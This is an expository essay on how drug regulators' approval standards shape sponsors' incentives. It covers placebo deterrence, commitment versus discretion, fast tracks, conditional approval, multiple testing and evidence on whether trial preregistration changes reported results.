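Bates and colleagues check three simplified versions of the FDA's rules by calculating what a company could expect to earn by submitting a placebo. The "standard" protocol requires two trials, both significant at 5 percent in a two-sided test with the effect in the right direction, so a placebo passes each with probability 2.5 percent. The "modernized" protocol requires one trial significant at the 1 percent level. In the "accelerated" protocol, the company runs two trials and only one must succeed. The trials cost $50 million in total.

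| Protocol | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected gain if approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| Modernized | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Accelerated | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

Testing a placebo therefore breaks even if the product would earn a profit, if approved, of $80 billion under the first protocol, $10 billion under the second and about $1 billion under the third. Bates and colleagues conclude that the two-trial rule deters bluffing for all but the most profitable drugs and that looser rules may not. They worry about proposals to relax the level to as much as 30 percent for some diseases. The analysis behind those proposals leaves out how sponsors would react.

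The cost of $50 million is deliberately low, because a company submitting a placebo would want small, cheap trials. The average Phase III cost of a drug is $255 million by one of the higher estimates cited, which would multiply each break-even profit by about five. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation, and insurers who refuse to pay much for a drug with marginal evidence. The last column seems the least realistic, since a drug that does nothing is unlikely to earn $100 billion before people discover that it doesn't work. The $10 billion entry in the accelerated row is more worrying, although the FDA is usually stricter than this protocol.

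### Cheap trials and several claims at once

The sponsor partly controls the cost of the trial. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), the sponsor chooses how many patients to enrol and pays a fixed cost plus a cost per patient. A larger trial is better at separating a real benefit from chance, which helps a good product and hurts a bad one. A sponsor with a bad product therefore runs the smallest trial the regulator allows.

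They show that there is a critical significance level below which no false approvals occur and above which they become more common. Setting the significance level below this point never helps the regulator, whatever its prior and however it weighs the two errors, because a stricter level only excludes more good products. A product exactly as good as the existing treatment passes with probability α in a trial of any size, so the critical level equals the cost of the smallest permitted trial divided by the revenue from approval. The regulator can therefore raise the critical level by requiring a minimum number of patients.

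In their model, relaxing the standard can also increase the failure rate among the good products that sponsors submit, even though more good products win approval overall. The easier test attracts products that are only slightly better than the existing treatment, and these often fail. A regulator that studies only its own files sees only the rising failure rate.

Using public data on cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines, Hossain and colleagues find that a level of 5 percent is about right for a drug with the median revenue in its class. For a cancer drug with revenue of around $5 billion, the critical level is between 10 and 20 percent. They call the data rough. The estimated levels are also too high for a company that already has an abandoned drug, because the fixed costs used to calculate them include research and development. The company has already spent that money, so only the cost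 of the trial can deter it.

A trial can also test several claims together, for instance that a drug works in each of several groups of patients, with a separate approval for each group. A sponsor testing J worthless claims expects to earn α × J × b, so the deterrent level for each claim is

C(J) / (J × b)

where C(J) is the cost of a trial that tests J claims. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, derive this rule for claims of equal importance. If extra claims cost nothing to test, the regulator has to divide the level by the number of claims, which statisticians know as the Bonferroni correction. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of claims, no correction is needed, because the sponsor pays in full for each extra chance of a lucky result.

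Drug trials fall in between. Using published data on trial costs, Viviano and colleagues calculate that a level of 5 percent for one claim should become 3.2 percent for each of two claims and 2.6 percent for each of three, and should never go below 1.4 percent. These figures correspond to a trial in which 72 percent of the cost of testing one claim is fixed and the other 28 percent recurs with each further claim. A common statistical correction gives 2.5 percent for two claims and 1.7 percent for three, and keeps falling towards zero as claims are added.

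### Why deterrence needs a commitment

So far the regulator has applied the test as announced. Suppose instead that it can decide freely after seeing the results, and that in the running example only sponsors with good products are testing. One good product in ten fails. The regulator reasons that a product that failed must still be good, because only good products are tested, so it approves the product. Sponsors with bad products then start testing too, because even a failed test would lead to approval and a profit of 10 − 4 = 6.

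Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) uses this argument in a model of a regulator that can't commit to a standard in advance. If only firms with better products applied, the regulator would accept every application, and firms with worse products would then apply too. In equilibrium, therefore, some firms with worse products apply, and the regulator rejects some applications unpredictably.

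In the running example, four of the 40 good products fail the test. Sponsors submit bad products until four of those fail too, which takes about six of the 60. A failed product is then equally likely to be good or bad, so the regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting it, and it approves one in seven. This gives a bad product an approval probability of 0.3 + 0.7/7 = 0.4, just enough for its sponsor to break even. The value to the regulator falls from 0.36 to 0.34.

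That loss from discretion is small, but it is much larger in the billion-dollar example. Suppose the regulator there also gains 1 from approving a good drug and loses 1 from approving a bad one, and sees only whether a drug passed. Bad drugs enter until a drug that passes is as likely to be bad as good, which happens at 16 bad drugs for each good one. Approval is then worth nothing to the regulator. If it could commit to approving slightly fewer than one in five of the drugs that pass, no bad drug would enter and it would gain about 0.16 per good drug. In these examples, commitment matters most when approval is worth far more than the trial costs.

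The regulator here is tempted to be too lenient after a failure, whereas Henry and Ottaviani's is tempted to ask for more evidence after a success.

### Traces in the FDA's record

In Carpenter and Ting's model, the firm knows more than the regulator but isn't certain of its product's quality. It can run up to two experiments, whose results the regulator also sees, before submitting or withdrawing the product. The regulator judges an application partly by how much the firm spent on experiments. If experiments are expensive, a firm with a weak product is tempted to submit early instead of running another, so the regulator distrusts early applications and approves fewer of them. A firm that keeps paying for expensive experiments shows confidence in its product, so the regulator trusts it more and approves more of its applications, including more for bad products.

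Large, experienced firms presumably experiment more cheaply. The model therefore predicts that, among larger firms, false approvals become more common as firm size increases if development was short, and less common if it was long.

Carpenter and Ting tested this on drugs the FDA had approved. Nobody can observe a false approval directly, so they used signs of one. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they counted the lines of serious warnings later added to the label. For 1,071 more recent drugs, they checked whether another rich country had withdrawn the drug and whether at least five such countries had never had it on the market. They measured a firm's size by the number of drugs it had previously taken into human trials.

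Both data sets supported the prediction for long development, the more surprising of the two. The evidence for the short-development prediction was mixed, and its only clearly significant estimate came from a sample of 18 drugs.

This is an indirect test of whether firms respond to the standard they expect. Carpenter and Ting had reliable clinical histories for 16,723 drugs, of which firms had submitted 2,789, but they analysed only approved drugs. They estimated how long firms expected a review to take, but had no measure of how much evidence firms expected the FDA to demand. The pattern of errors fits a model in which firms and the regulator anticipate each other, but it doesn't show how many bad drugs a stricter standard would stop firms from submitting.

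In Tetenov's model, a higher cost of applying deters more bad products at any given significance level. Carpenter and Ting model a regulator that doesn't commit to a standard in advance, and there a higher cost makes applications more credible, so the regulator relaxes its standard and false approvals increase. Carpenter and Ting looked for this effect after a 1992 law made applying cheaper by shortening FDA reviews. Faster review was associated with fewer signs of error, but the result was significant only for drugs missing from foreign markets, and other changes over the same years could explain it.

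### Sponsors that don't know either

One objection is that companies often don't know whether their drugs work. According to an industry figure reproduced in Tetenov's slides, 16 percent of medicines entering clinical trials win approval. Many of the failures come in early, cheaper trials, but companies would be unlikely to pay for so many if they already knew which drugs worked.

Bates and colleagues, who assume that the sponsor is fully informed, reply that the supply of abandoned drug candidates is seemingly endless, and that a standard that makes them worth testing will attract them. This is a good reason to want at least the deterrent level, but it doesn't show that the deterrent level is enough.

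Suppose the sponsor has only a probability distribution over its product's quality. The regulator doesn't know this distribution but would accept it as reasonable if it did. Under some further conditions, which normally distributed trial results satisfy, Tetenov proves that at the level c/b such a sponsor will not run any trial that would leave the regulator worse off on average. The rule therefore still protects the regulator in the worst case.

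His proof depends on defining a product of quality zero as one whose approval would neither help nor harm the regulator. Any harmful product passes less often than a product of quality zero. Bates and colleagues treat a drug with no effect as harmful, because patients pay for it and suffer its side effects. Under that assumption, sponsors who are unsure whether their drugs work are a problem. In their example, a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $200 million, so the deterrent level is exactly 5 percent. If a company gives its drug a 1 percent chance of working, the drug passes with probability 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0575. That chance is worth $11.5 million, more than the $10 million cost, so the company runs the trial. If many companies like this one do the same, 86 percent of the drugs they get approved will be bad.

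Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the level may have to be stricter than the deterrent level, but they don't say by how much. If every drug is either good or bad, the level has to be roughly c/b divided by 1 + L/G, where L is the regulator's loss from a false approval and G is its gain from approving a good drug. If L equals G, the level has to be about half of c/b, which is 2.6 percent in the example if the power stays at 80 percent. The company with the 1 percent chance would then stay out. If L is nine times G, the level falls to about 0.5 percent.

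The regulator could also change the null hypothesis, so that a sponsor has to show that its drug's benefit outweighs the cost and the side effects, not just that the benefit is greater than zero. A drug at the boundary would then do no net harm, and Tetenov's proof would apply at the original level of c/b.

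## When the promised standard should be lenient, strict or revisable

In Henry and Ottaviani's basic model the regulator promises a lower standard than it will later want, while in the deterrence models it promises a higher one. Both follow from the same reasoning. A regulator that decides after seeing the results takes the tested products as given, but one that decides beforehand also considers how its standard affects which products sponsors test and how long they keep testing. A lower standard brings more testing. The regulator should promise to be more lenient than it will later want if the extra testing is worth having, and stricter if the extra testing is mostly of weak products.

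### A regulator that counts the cost of research

The regulator in the basic model pays nothing for tests, so it never wants to discourage testing. Henry and Ottaviani also consider a regulator that acts for society and counts the sponsor's testing costs as well as patients' health. The price patients pay for the product is a transfer and cancels out of society's total, but it still matters because a higher price makes the sponsor more eager to test.

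An invented example shows why such a regulator might promise to be strict. A product is good with probability 0.3, its only test costs 4, and approval is worth 10 to the sponsor. Good products again pass with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.3. In the same units, an approved product benefits society by 20 if it is good and harms it by 20 if it is bad. The product passes with probability 0.48, so the sponsor expects a profit of 0.48 × 10 − 4 = 0.8 and runs the test. A product that passes is good with probability 0.56, so approving it is worth an expected 2.5 to society, and the regulator approves.

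But only about half the products pass, so the average benefit per product tested is 1.2. The test costs 4, so society loses 2.8 on each product tested. The regulator can't prevent this by deciding case by case, because the sponsor has already spent the 4 by the time the regulator sees the result. A promise to approve only on stronger evidence than one test can provide keeps the sponsor from testing at all. If approval were worth less than 8.33 to the sponsor, it wouldn't test anyway, and the regulator wouldn't need the promise.

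Henry and Ottaviani's Proposition 8 gives the general result for the continuous model. At low prices the sponsor tests too little, so the regulator promises a lower standard than it would apply under discretion. At one critical price, discretion already gives the best outcome for society, and a promise adds nothing. Between that price and an upper limit, beyond which the proposition doesn't apply, the sponsor persists too long with unpromising products, so the regulator promises a higher standard. If the prior is low enough, the regulator blocks research by setting a standard so high that no sponsor would try to reach it.

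Henry and Ottaviani compare blocking to the FDA's power to put human trials on hold. The FDA put 8.9 percent of the 1,410 applications it received in 2013 on hold, and later let about half of those proceed. The comparison is loose, since a hold is a decision about one application and not a standard announced in advance. They also mention a 2017 newspaper report that 1,000 immunotherapy trials were competing for too few patients. That shortage seems a better argument for strictness than their model provides, because a sponsor that uses up scarce patients leaves fewer for other sponsors, whereas in the model it bears the whole cost of its research itself.

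A government that can't make binding promises can still be strict, though more crudely, by letting someone stricter decide. Patients demand more evidence than a regulator concerned with society's total welfare, because they pay for the product. Henry and Ottaviani show that when sponsors can make only one request, leaving the decision to patients or their doctors can prevent wasteful research. They suggest that this was one benefit of leaving early drug evaluation to the medical profession.

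### Sponsors that can buy a better score

Strictness also helps when sponsors can improve their test results without improving their products. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) models settings such as university admissions, hiring and loans. An applicant knows its quality and can spend effort to raise its expected score. This is easier for good applicants. The regulator sees a score that combines effort with noise, and approves the applicant if the score is above a cut-off.

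If the regulator can't commit to a cut-off in advance, it sets the cut-off where applicants with exactly that score are, on average, just worth approving. This makes sense once the scores are in, but it ignores how the cut-off affects effort. All the good applicants aim for the cut-off, and so do some of the moderately bad ones. If the regulator can commit, it raises the cut-off until only good applicants make the effort.

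In one of Si and Zhou's examples, applicants' quality is spread evenly between 5 and 15, and an applicant is worth approving if its quality is above 11. Their formulas imply that, when there is almost no noise, a regulator without commitment approves everyone above about 7.8, so 45 percent of the applicants it approves are bad. A regulator with commitment sets the cut-off at 11 and approves only good applicants. When the test is noisier, the higher cut-off also leads the regulator to reject many good applicants.

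The title refers to the further result that a regulator that decides after the test can lose from a more precise test, while one that commits to a cut-off always gains. A more precise test rewards effort more reliably, so more bad applicants make the effort. When the test is already very precise, added precision removes few random errors, and the harm from the extra bad applicants outweighs that benefit. How far this applies to product approval depends on how easily a sponsor can raise the score without improving the product.

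| Model | Who knows the product's quality | Who pays for the evidence | Problem the promise solves | Promised standard compared with discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and Ottaviani, basic model | Neither side | Sponsor | Sponsor gives up too soon | Lower |
| The same, counting research costs, low price | Neither side | Sponsor | Sponsor gives up too soon | Lower |
| The same, counting research costs, high price | Neither side | Sponsor | Sponsor tests too many weak products | Higher |
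| Tetenov | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsors of bad products hope for a lucky pass | Higher |
| Si and Zhou | Sponsor | Sponsor | Bad applicants buy good scores | Higher |

A regulator may face some sponsors who abandon good products early and others who submit bad ones. With a single fixed standard, it can't be lenient to the first group and strict to the second. It can partly do both with a standard that changes during testing in a way it announces beforehand.

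### A standard that falls after bad news

McClellan considers a sponsor that is about to quit because of disappointing results. Under a fixed standard, the sponsor quits and the regulator gets nothing. The regulator would do better to lower the standard a little at that point, provided the new standard is still above the regulator's break-even belief. The sponsor then continues testing, and the product's results may still improve.

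McClellan proves that the best rule keeps the standard fixed until the evidence falls to the point where the sponsor would quit. From there, each time the evidence reaches a new low, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the sponsor testing, and never raises it again, even if the results improve. If the evidence falls to a fixed lower limit, testing ends and the regulator rejects the product. The rule depends only on the current evidence and the lowest point it has reached.

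With the values used earlier to compare the three arrangements, the standard under McClellan's rule starts at about 0.95 and stays there as long as the belief remains above 0.30. The standard falls to 0.82 if the belief drops to 0.18, and if the belief drops to 0.08, the standard reaches the break-even level of 0.5 and testing ends. The rule is worth 0.27 to the regulator, compared with 0.21 for the best fixed promise and 0.15 under discretion. It is worth only 0.2 to the sponsor, compared with 1.6 under the fixed promise.

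The starting standard of 0.95 is slightly above the 0.94 that the regulator would apply under discretion, so the leniency in the basic model comes partly from having to choose a single standard. With a single standard, the regulator has to be lenient to every product to keep discouraged sponsors testing. If it can revise the standard, it can be lenient only to products whose sponsors would otherwise quit. As a result, approved products that took longer to test are more likely to be bad than those approved sooner.

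In practice, a regulator can lower the standard by allowing another trial after a failed one, with the same pass mark. The earlier failure still counts against the product, so the total evidence is weaker than if it had passed the first trial. McClellan also gives the example of Alzheimer's drugs, for which the FDA proposed in 2018 to drop one of the criteria for a successful trial after many failures had discouraged companies. But those failures involved different companies' drugs, whereas the model concerns a single product.

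### Why a fast track needs a penalty

So far the analysis has assumed that the sponsor and the regulator know the same things. If the sponsor has private information, a standard that falls after bad news becomes risky because it attracts sponsors who expect bad news. McClellan therefore lets the regulator offer two tracks, and sponsors choose one by reporting how confident they are in their product.

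A sponsor that reports high confidence can get a fast track with a low initial standard. If its results fall to a stated failure line, it loses the fast track and the standard jumps up. The jump is large enough that a sponsor that exaggerated its confidence would quit, but an honest one would continue. If the results get worse still, the regulator gradually lowers the standard again. A sponsor with a weak product considers itself more likely to hit the failure line, so the threat of the jump deters it more from claiming high confidence. A sponsor that reports low confidence gets a standard that only falls.

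McClellan sees the same features in the FDA's expedited programmes, under which the agency offers easier standards and can remove a drug after poor trial results. The resemblance is partial, because the FDA admits drugs for serious conditions with an unmet medical need, and a company can meet that requirement without having any confidence in its drug. The agency might have chosen the same design only to get drugs to very sick patients sooner.

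Higher testing costs for the sponsor always hurt the regulator when both sides know the same things, but they can help the regulator when the sponsor knows more, because sponsors with weak products are less willing to pay them. McClellan takes this as a reason to have companies pay for their own trials.

### Selling the product before the final test

A regulator can also encourage testing by letting the company earn money sooner. Under *conditional approval*, a company sells its drug after the smaller early trials while it runs the large confirmatory one, and the regulator withdraws the drug if the results are disappointing. *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a promised final standard that is lower than the one the regulator will later want. In the model, the company and the regulator have the same beliefs about how well the drug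 works, but only the company knows what the confirmatory trial will cost.

When prices don't fall later through competition or price controls, the best policy is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The regulator opens a share *a* of the market to the drug during the trial and promises final approval if the drug's measured efficacy reaches η. The company accepts if its trial costs less than

a + (λ₀ + λ₁ × a) × P(efficacy is at least η)

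The first term is revenue during the trial, in units where the whole market is worth 1. The bracket is revenue after final approval, which grows with *a* because doctors and patients already know the drug. The regulator can therefore attract companies with more expensive trials by raising *a* or lowering η. If it is confident that the trial is cheap enough that the company would run it anyway, it offers no leniency.

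Xu and colleagues estimate that one drug with poor prospects is worth $187 million to the regulator if it uses neither tool, $231 million with leniency alone, and $270 million with conditional approval, whether or not leniency is added. Nearly all the value in their calibration comes from conditional approval, probably because early sales can help patients as well as the company, while leniency pays the company only when its drug has missed the normal standard. Leniency is relatively more important for drugs with lower expected value.

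The promise of leniency is also harder to keep here than in Henry and Ottaviani's model, where the regulator is tempted to ask for more evidence about a product it already thinks worth approving. In Xu and colleagues' model, the regulator may have to approve a drug after the confirmatory trial has shown that it does more harm than good, given its price, and a regulator that could back out would always do so. With conditional approval, the company has already earned some revenue before that decision, so less of its reward depends on the regulator keeping its promise.

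### Refunding part of the cost

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* keeps the standard fixed and changes the sponsor's costs. The sponsor chooses the size of each trial. The regulator turns every result into an e-value, multiplies the e-values, and approves when the product reaches 1/κ, where κ is a tolerated rate of false approvals fixed in advance. If κ is 5 percent, the product has to reach 20. In the running example, a pass has an e-value of 3, so three passes in a row would be enough. The limit on false approvals holds no matter how long the sponsor keeps testing.

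The regulator refunds its share of the testing costs only if the product wins approval. In the two-test example, that share would have to be about 79 percent, twice the 39 percent that would be enough if the regulator paid regardless of the result.

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* reports gains in social utility of more than 35 percent over standard protocols in simulations with data on antibiotics. The standard protocols are not sequential, so the figure does not show how much of the gain comes from the subsidy.

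A refund also weakens deterrence, because it adds to what a sponsor collects after passing by luck. With a 79 percent refund, the deterrent level for a single test costing 4 falls from 0.40 to 0.30. This problem doesn't arise in the proposal's own model, where the sponsor is as unsure about the product as the regulator.

### The case against commitment

A regulator that can commit to a standard in advance may do more harm than one with less power. Henry and Ottaviani compare arrangements by the sum of the regulator's and the sponsor's payoffs. If tests are free and nobody minds waiting, commitment is ideal, because the regulator can demand near certainty and the sponsor will provide it. With a single take-it-or-leave-it request, too many bad products are approved.

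The comparison changes when research is costly. Henry and Ottaviani show in Proposition 4 that sponsors then give up too soon under all three arrangements, and that the problem is smallest under the single request. If research is expensive enough, society should also accept more false approvals than even the single request produces, so any higher standard makes matters worse. It follows, in part (b) of Proposition 5, that above a certain research cost, leaving authority with the sponsor gives a higher total than commitment. If people discount the future heavily enough, this is true at any cost. The result also holds against McClellan's falling standard, which never goes below the break-even belief at which a single request would already succeed.

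In the illustrative comparison of the three arrangements, commitment gives a higher total than the single request only if a good product is worth at least about two and a half times as much to patients as approval is to the sponsor. Many drugs probably meet this condition, but some don't.

This is a good argument against giving a strong veto to a regulator that ignores research costs and profits, but a weaker one against commitment itself. Henry and Ottaviani note that a regulator that counts everyone's payoffs and can commit never gains by handing the decision to someone else. The result also assumes that sponsors know no more than the regulator. If they know more, approving at the break-even belief encourages them to submit the bad products that Tetenov's regulator keeps out.

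Another objection is that the regulator may promise the wrong standard, because the best fixed promise depends on the prior and the regulator's prior may be mistaken. In the illustrative example, moving from a prior of 0.4 to a standard of 0.82 takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 6.8. If the true prior is 0.2, the same evidence gives a belief of only 0.63, which still justifies approval. If it is 0.1, the belief is 0.43, and the regulator has promised to approve a product it should reject. A regulator with discretion could correct the mistake as soon as it noticed.

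McClellan proves that the best falling standard, expressed as a belief, is the same for every prior. The regulator therefore doesn't need a prior to choose the standard, but it still needs one to work out how much evidence a sponsor must produce to reach it.

### Promises that allow for surprises

The most serious objection to fixing the standard in advance is that no one can foresee every result. Suppose the regulator in the two-test example promises to approve a product after one pass, but some passing products turn out to have an unexpected hazard. Approving one of these is worth −1 to the regulator. If it must approve them anyway, the promise is still better for it than discretion, under which no one tests, when fewer than a quarter of passing products have the hazard, and worse when more than a quarter do.

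The regulator could write exceptions into the promise, for example by announcing that it will approve after one pass unless a serious new hazard appears. It would then avoid the harm and still get most of the testing.

The exception can deter the sponsor from testing, because the sponsor has to consider how often the regulator will use it. If each test costs 4 and approval is worth 10, the sponsor starts testing only if it thinks the chance of losing approval after a pass is at most about 26 percent. If genuine hazards appear in 10 percent of passing products, the sponsor will tolerate at most a further 16 percentage points of risk that the regulator will invoke a hazard as a pretext. If it suspects a higher risk, it won't test, even if the regulator is completely honest. A milder exception would deter testing less. If a hazard led only to a request for the second test, and the sponsor expected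 its usual chance of passing it, the sponsor would start testing even if it put the chance of such a request at up to 37 percent.

An exception to the promised standard creates less suspicion when both sides can check the reason for it. In McClellan's rule for a sponsor without private information, the standard changes only when the evidence reaches a new low, which both sides can see, and the change always favours the sponsor. McClellan shows that this outcome can arise even if the regulator cannot commit to the rule. When the sponsor has private information, the rule does depend on commitment, because the regulator may have to approve some products even when it expects a loss from approving them.

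An exception for unforeseen hazards is harder to trust because it works against the sponsor and relies on the regulator's judgement. The regulator can reduce suspicion by naming the kinds of finding that would count, requiring a second test where possible instead of rejecting outright, and letting an outside panel decide whether the exception applies. But a narrower exception will miss more unforeseen hazards. An exception that let the regulator revise the standard whenever it thought circumstances had changed would miss none, but a sponsor would be right to see it as leaving the standard to the regulator's discretion.

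## Fixing the analysis before the data are seen

A 5 percent limit on false approvals means little if the sponsor can choose which result it applies to. A drug trial measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, in many kinds of patient. A sponsor that chooses among these outcomes and patient groups after seeing the results gets several chances to pass, and the rate of false approvals rises well above 5 percent.

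### Several chances to pass

Suppose a worthless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing on any one outcome, and the sponsor measures 20 independent outcomes. The chance that the drug fails on all of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the chance that it passes on at least one is 64 percent. If the sponsor instead splits the patients into ten separate groups and tests one outcome in each, the chance of at least one pass is 40 percent.

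The sponsor can also test a single outcome repeatedly as results come in and stop the first time it is significant. Five equally spaced tests, each at the 5 percent level, give a false positive about 14 percent of the time. Testing five independent outcomes once each would give at least one false positive 23 percent of the time. The rate is lower for repeated tests of one outcome because each test reuses the data from the earlier ones.

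| Number of tests | Independent outcomes | Looks at accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |

(The figures for looks count significant results in either direction. For a one-sided test they are slightly lower.)

Testing a worthless drug on 20 independent outcomes at the 5 percent level gives it a 64 percent chance of at least one significant result. Real outcomes are usually correlated, which lowers that chance. But a sponsor can combine outcomes, subgroups and interim looks at the data, so the number of tests may be far more than 20.

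Choosing the outcome after seeing the data undoes the deterrence in Tetenov's model. With his figures for the average drug, a company that tests a worthless drug at a true 5 percent level expects to lose $79 million. If it can choose among 20 independent outcomes, it expects to gain $395 million, and four outcomes are enough to make the trial profitable.

A regulator that reasons from beliefs also needs to know how many chances the sponsor had to find a significant result. Suppose a drug has a prior probability of 0.4 of being good, and a good drug affects one outcome, which a trial detects with probability 0.9. If the sponsor named that outcome in advance, a pass raises the belief to 0.92. If the sponsor tested 20 outcomes and mentions only that one of them was significant, the belief rises to 0.50, because a worthless drug would often produce the same report. The French mathematician Cournot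 described this problem in 1843, writing of a person who learns an experimenter's result but not how many attempts led to it (quoted in Ottaviani 2024, *Some Economics of Clinical Trials*).

### Three ways to restore the error rate

One remedy is to require the sponsor to name, before the trial starts, the *primary outcome* that will decide whether the trial succeeded. The sponsor can name several if the regulator sets a stricter significance level for each.

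A sponsor who wants to look at the data more than once can plan the number of looks and use a stricter limit at each. With five looks, testing at about 1.6 percent each time keeps the overall false positive rate at 5 percent. Another common plan is very strict early on and nearly normal at the end, with a limit of about 0.0005 percent at the first look and 4.1 percent at the last. Under this plan, a trial stops early only for overwhelming results and loses little power if it runs its full length.

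The remaining option is a test that stays valid whenever the sponsor stops. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) note in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* that the e-values described earlier have this property. If the regulator requires the evidence to multiply the odds that a product is good by 20, a bad product has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching that standard, however often the sponsor looks at the data. This is why Henry and Ottaviani can let their sponsor watch the evidence continuously. In the illustrative example, reaching the promised standard multiplies the odds by 6.8, so at most 15 percent of bad products can pass. In fact 11 percent passed, because sponsors gave up on some that might have passed later.

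Such a test protects against the sponsor choosing when to stop, but not against selective reporting. In Henry and Ottaviani's model the regulator sees every result. A regulator that doesn't see every result needs a record of what the sponsor planned to measure.

### Does registration change the results?

The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and from 2005 many leading medical journals made registration before enrolment a condition of publication. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs and supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials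 before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. Kaplan and Irvin point out that the investigators might therefore have reported a success in almost half of the trials if they hadn't declared a primary outcome beforehand.

But registration and publication date coincide completely in this sample, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow causal conclusions. They found that trials used placebos about as often as before, which rules out tougher comparisons as the explanation. However, ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The figures on deaths also suggest that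 registration isn't the whole explanation. Investigators have little freedom in how they count deaths from all causes, yet significant reductions in such deaths also became rarer, falling from 5 of the 24 earlier trials that reported them to at most 1 of the 25 later ones, though these numbers are too small to settle the matter. Null results are also common in very large trials generally. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), only 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

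Studies that compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period find much smaller differences. Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017), in *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, examined 1,122 trials published in December 2012. They found that 61 percent of the unregistered trials were positive, compared with 52 percent of the registered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and other features, registered trials were 13 percent less likely to be positive, with a confidence interval from 2 to 22 percent. The estimate was almost the same for trials registered in advance and for those registered late. Late registration does less to stop a sponsor from choosing its outcome, so the similarity suggests that part of the difference comes from which researchers register trials at all. The study found no difference among industry-funded trials, although that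 estimate is imprecise.

It is fairer to compare trials of the same treatment for the same condition. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, did this within 67 meta-analyses covering 322 trials. Trials not registered in advance tended to show larger benefits, with odds ratios 19 percent more favourable on average, but the confidence interval just included no difference. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026) found the same tendency in trials of exercise after knee replacement. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009), in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, compared registered and unregistered trials of new cancer drugs and, according to Dechartres and colleagues, found them equally likely to favour the drug.

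The best evidence that registration limits sponsors' choices comes from results close to the 5 percent significance threshold. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, analysed 4,810 drug trials that had reported exact results to ClinicalTrials.gov. If nobody selects or adjusts results, barely significant ones should be about as common as those that barely miss. Among trials not registered in advance, the density of primary results was 54 percent higher just on the significant side of the threshold than just on the other side. Trials registered in advance showed no such jump. Secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval, showed no jump in either group, as one would expect if sponsors were targeting the primary results.

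Decker and Ottaviani also compared trials by the same sponsor, which removes fixed differences between careful and careless companies. In a narrow band around the significance threshold, the share of significant results was about 12 percentage points lower for trials registered in advance. The estimate is only marginally significant and fades as the band widens, and sponsors chose whether to register early. The method also can't detect a sponsor that switches to an outcome far past the threshold, because the switch leaves no jump at the threshold. Still, the pattern is hard to explain without some selection in the unregistered trials. Registration probably stops sponsors from pushing many results over the threshold, but it seems unlikely to account for a fall from 57 to 8 percent.

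### Plans that arrive late or leave room

The large studies compare results and don't count how often sponsors depart from their registered plans. They do show that many registrations come too late to be commitments. Of the 225 registered trials in Dechartres and colleagues' sample, sponsors registered only 74 before the trial started or within a month afterward. They registered 54 after collecting the last data on the primary outcome, when they may already have known the result.

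Sponsors can also edit a registration at any time. The registry keeps the old versions but displays the latest one, so readers see that an outcome has changed only if they check the earlier versions. Decker and Ottaviani add that the law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for failing to report results, but that by April 2023 the FDA had issued four notices of non-compliance and collected no fines.

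Vague plans are a further problem because a sponsor can follow one and still choose the analysis after seeing the data. Fewer than half of the knee-replacement trials clearly defined a single primary outcome, and *Reflections on Preregistration* finds that plans in psychology and the social sciences often contain ambiguities. An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov has to name the primary outcome but not the full statistical analysis, so the sponsor can still choose, for example, how to handle data from patients who drop out. More detailed plans seem to help. A study by Brodeur and colleagues, summarised by Decker and Ottaviani, found that in economics experiments registration alone made no difference to signs of selection, while complete analysis plans reduced them.

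### The regulator's own freedom

A regulator can undo the protection of a fixed analysis by overriding the result. Suppose it holds the sponsor to one outcome and one look at the data, but approves one in ten of the products that fail, for reasons unrelated to their quality. A worthless product is then approved with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, about the same as with five unplanned looks.

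Recht gives a general argument for binding both sides. In one of his examples, an agency agrees to approve a treatment if the correlation between receiving it and doing well is at least t/√n, where n is the number of patients and t is a threshold fixed beforehand. With 400 patients and t = 1.96, the correlation must be at least 0.098. If the treatment does nothing, random assignment typically produces a correlation of about 0.05. For outcomes that either happen or don't, this rule is the same as a standard test at the 5 percent level.

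Recht sees regulation as the main purpose of such a test. Drug companies want to sell drugs and academics want to publish papers, and the test limits what they can get accepted. He separates this from working out afterwards what the data show about the world, which he considers too complex and subjective for a fixed formula. The 5 percent error rate describes how a procedure performs over the results it might produce, so it holds only if everyone follows the procedure whatever the result, and it does not apply to an analysis chosen because of the data.

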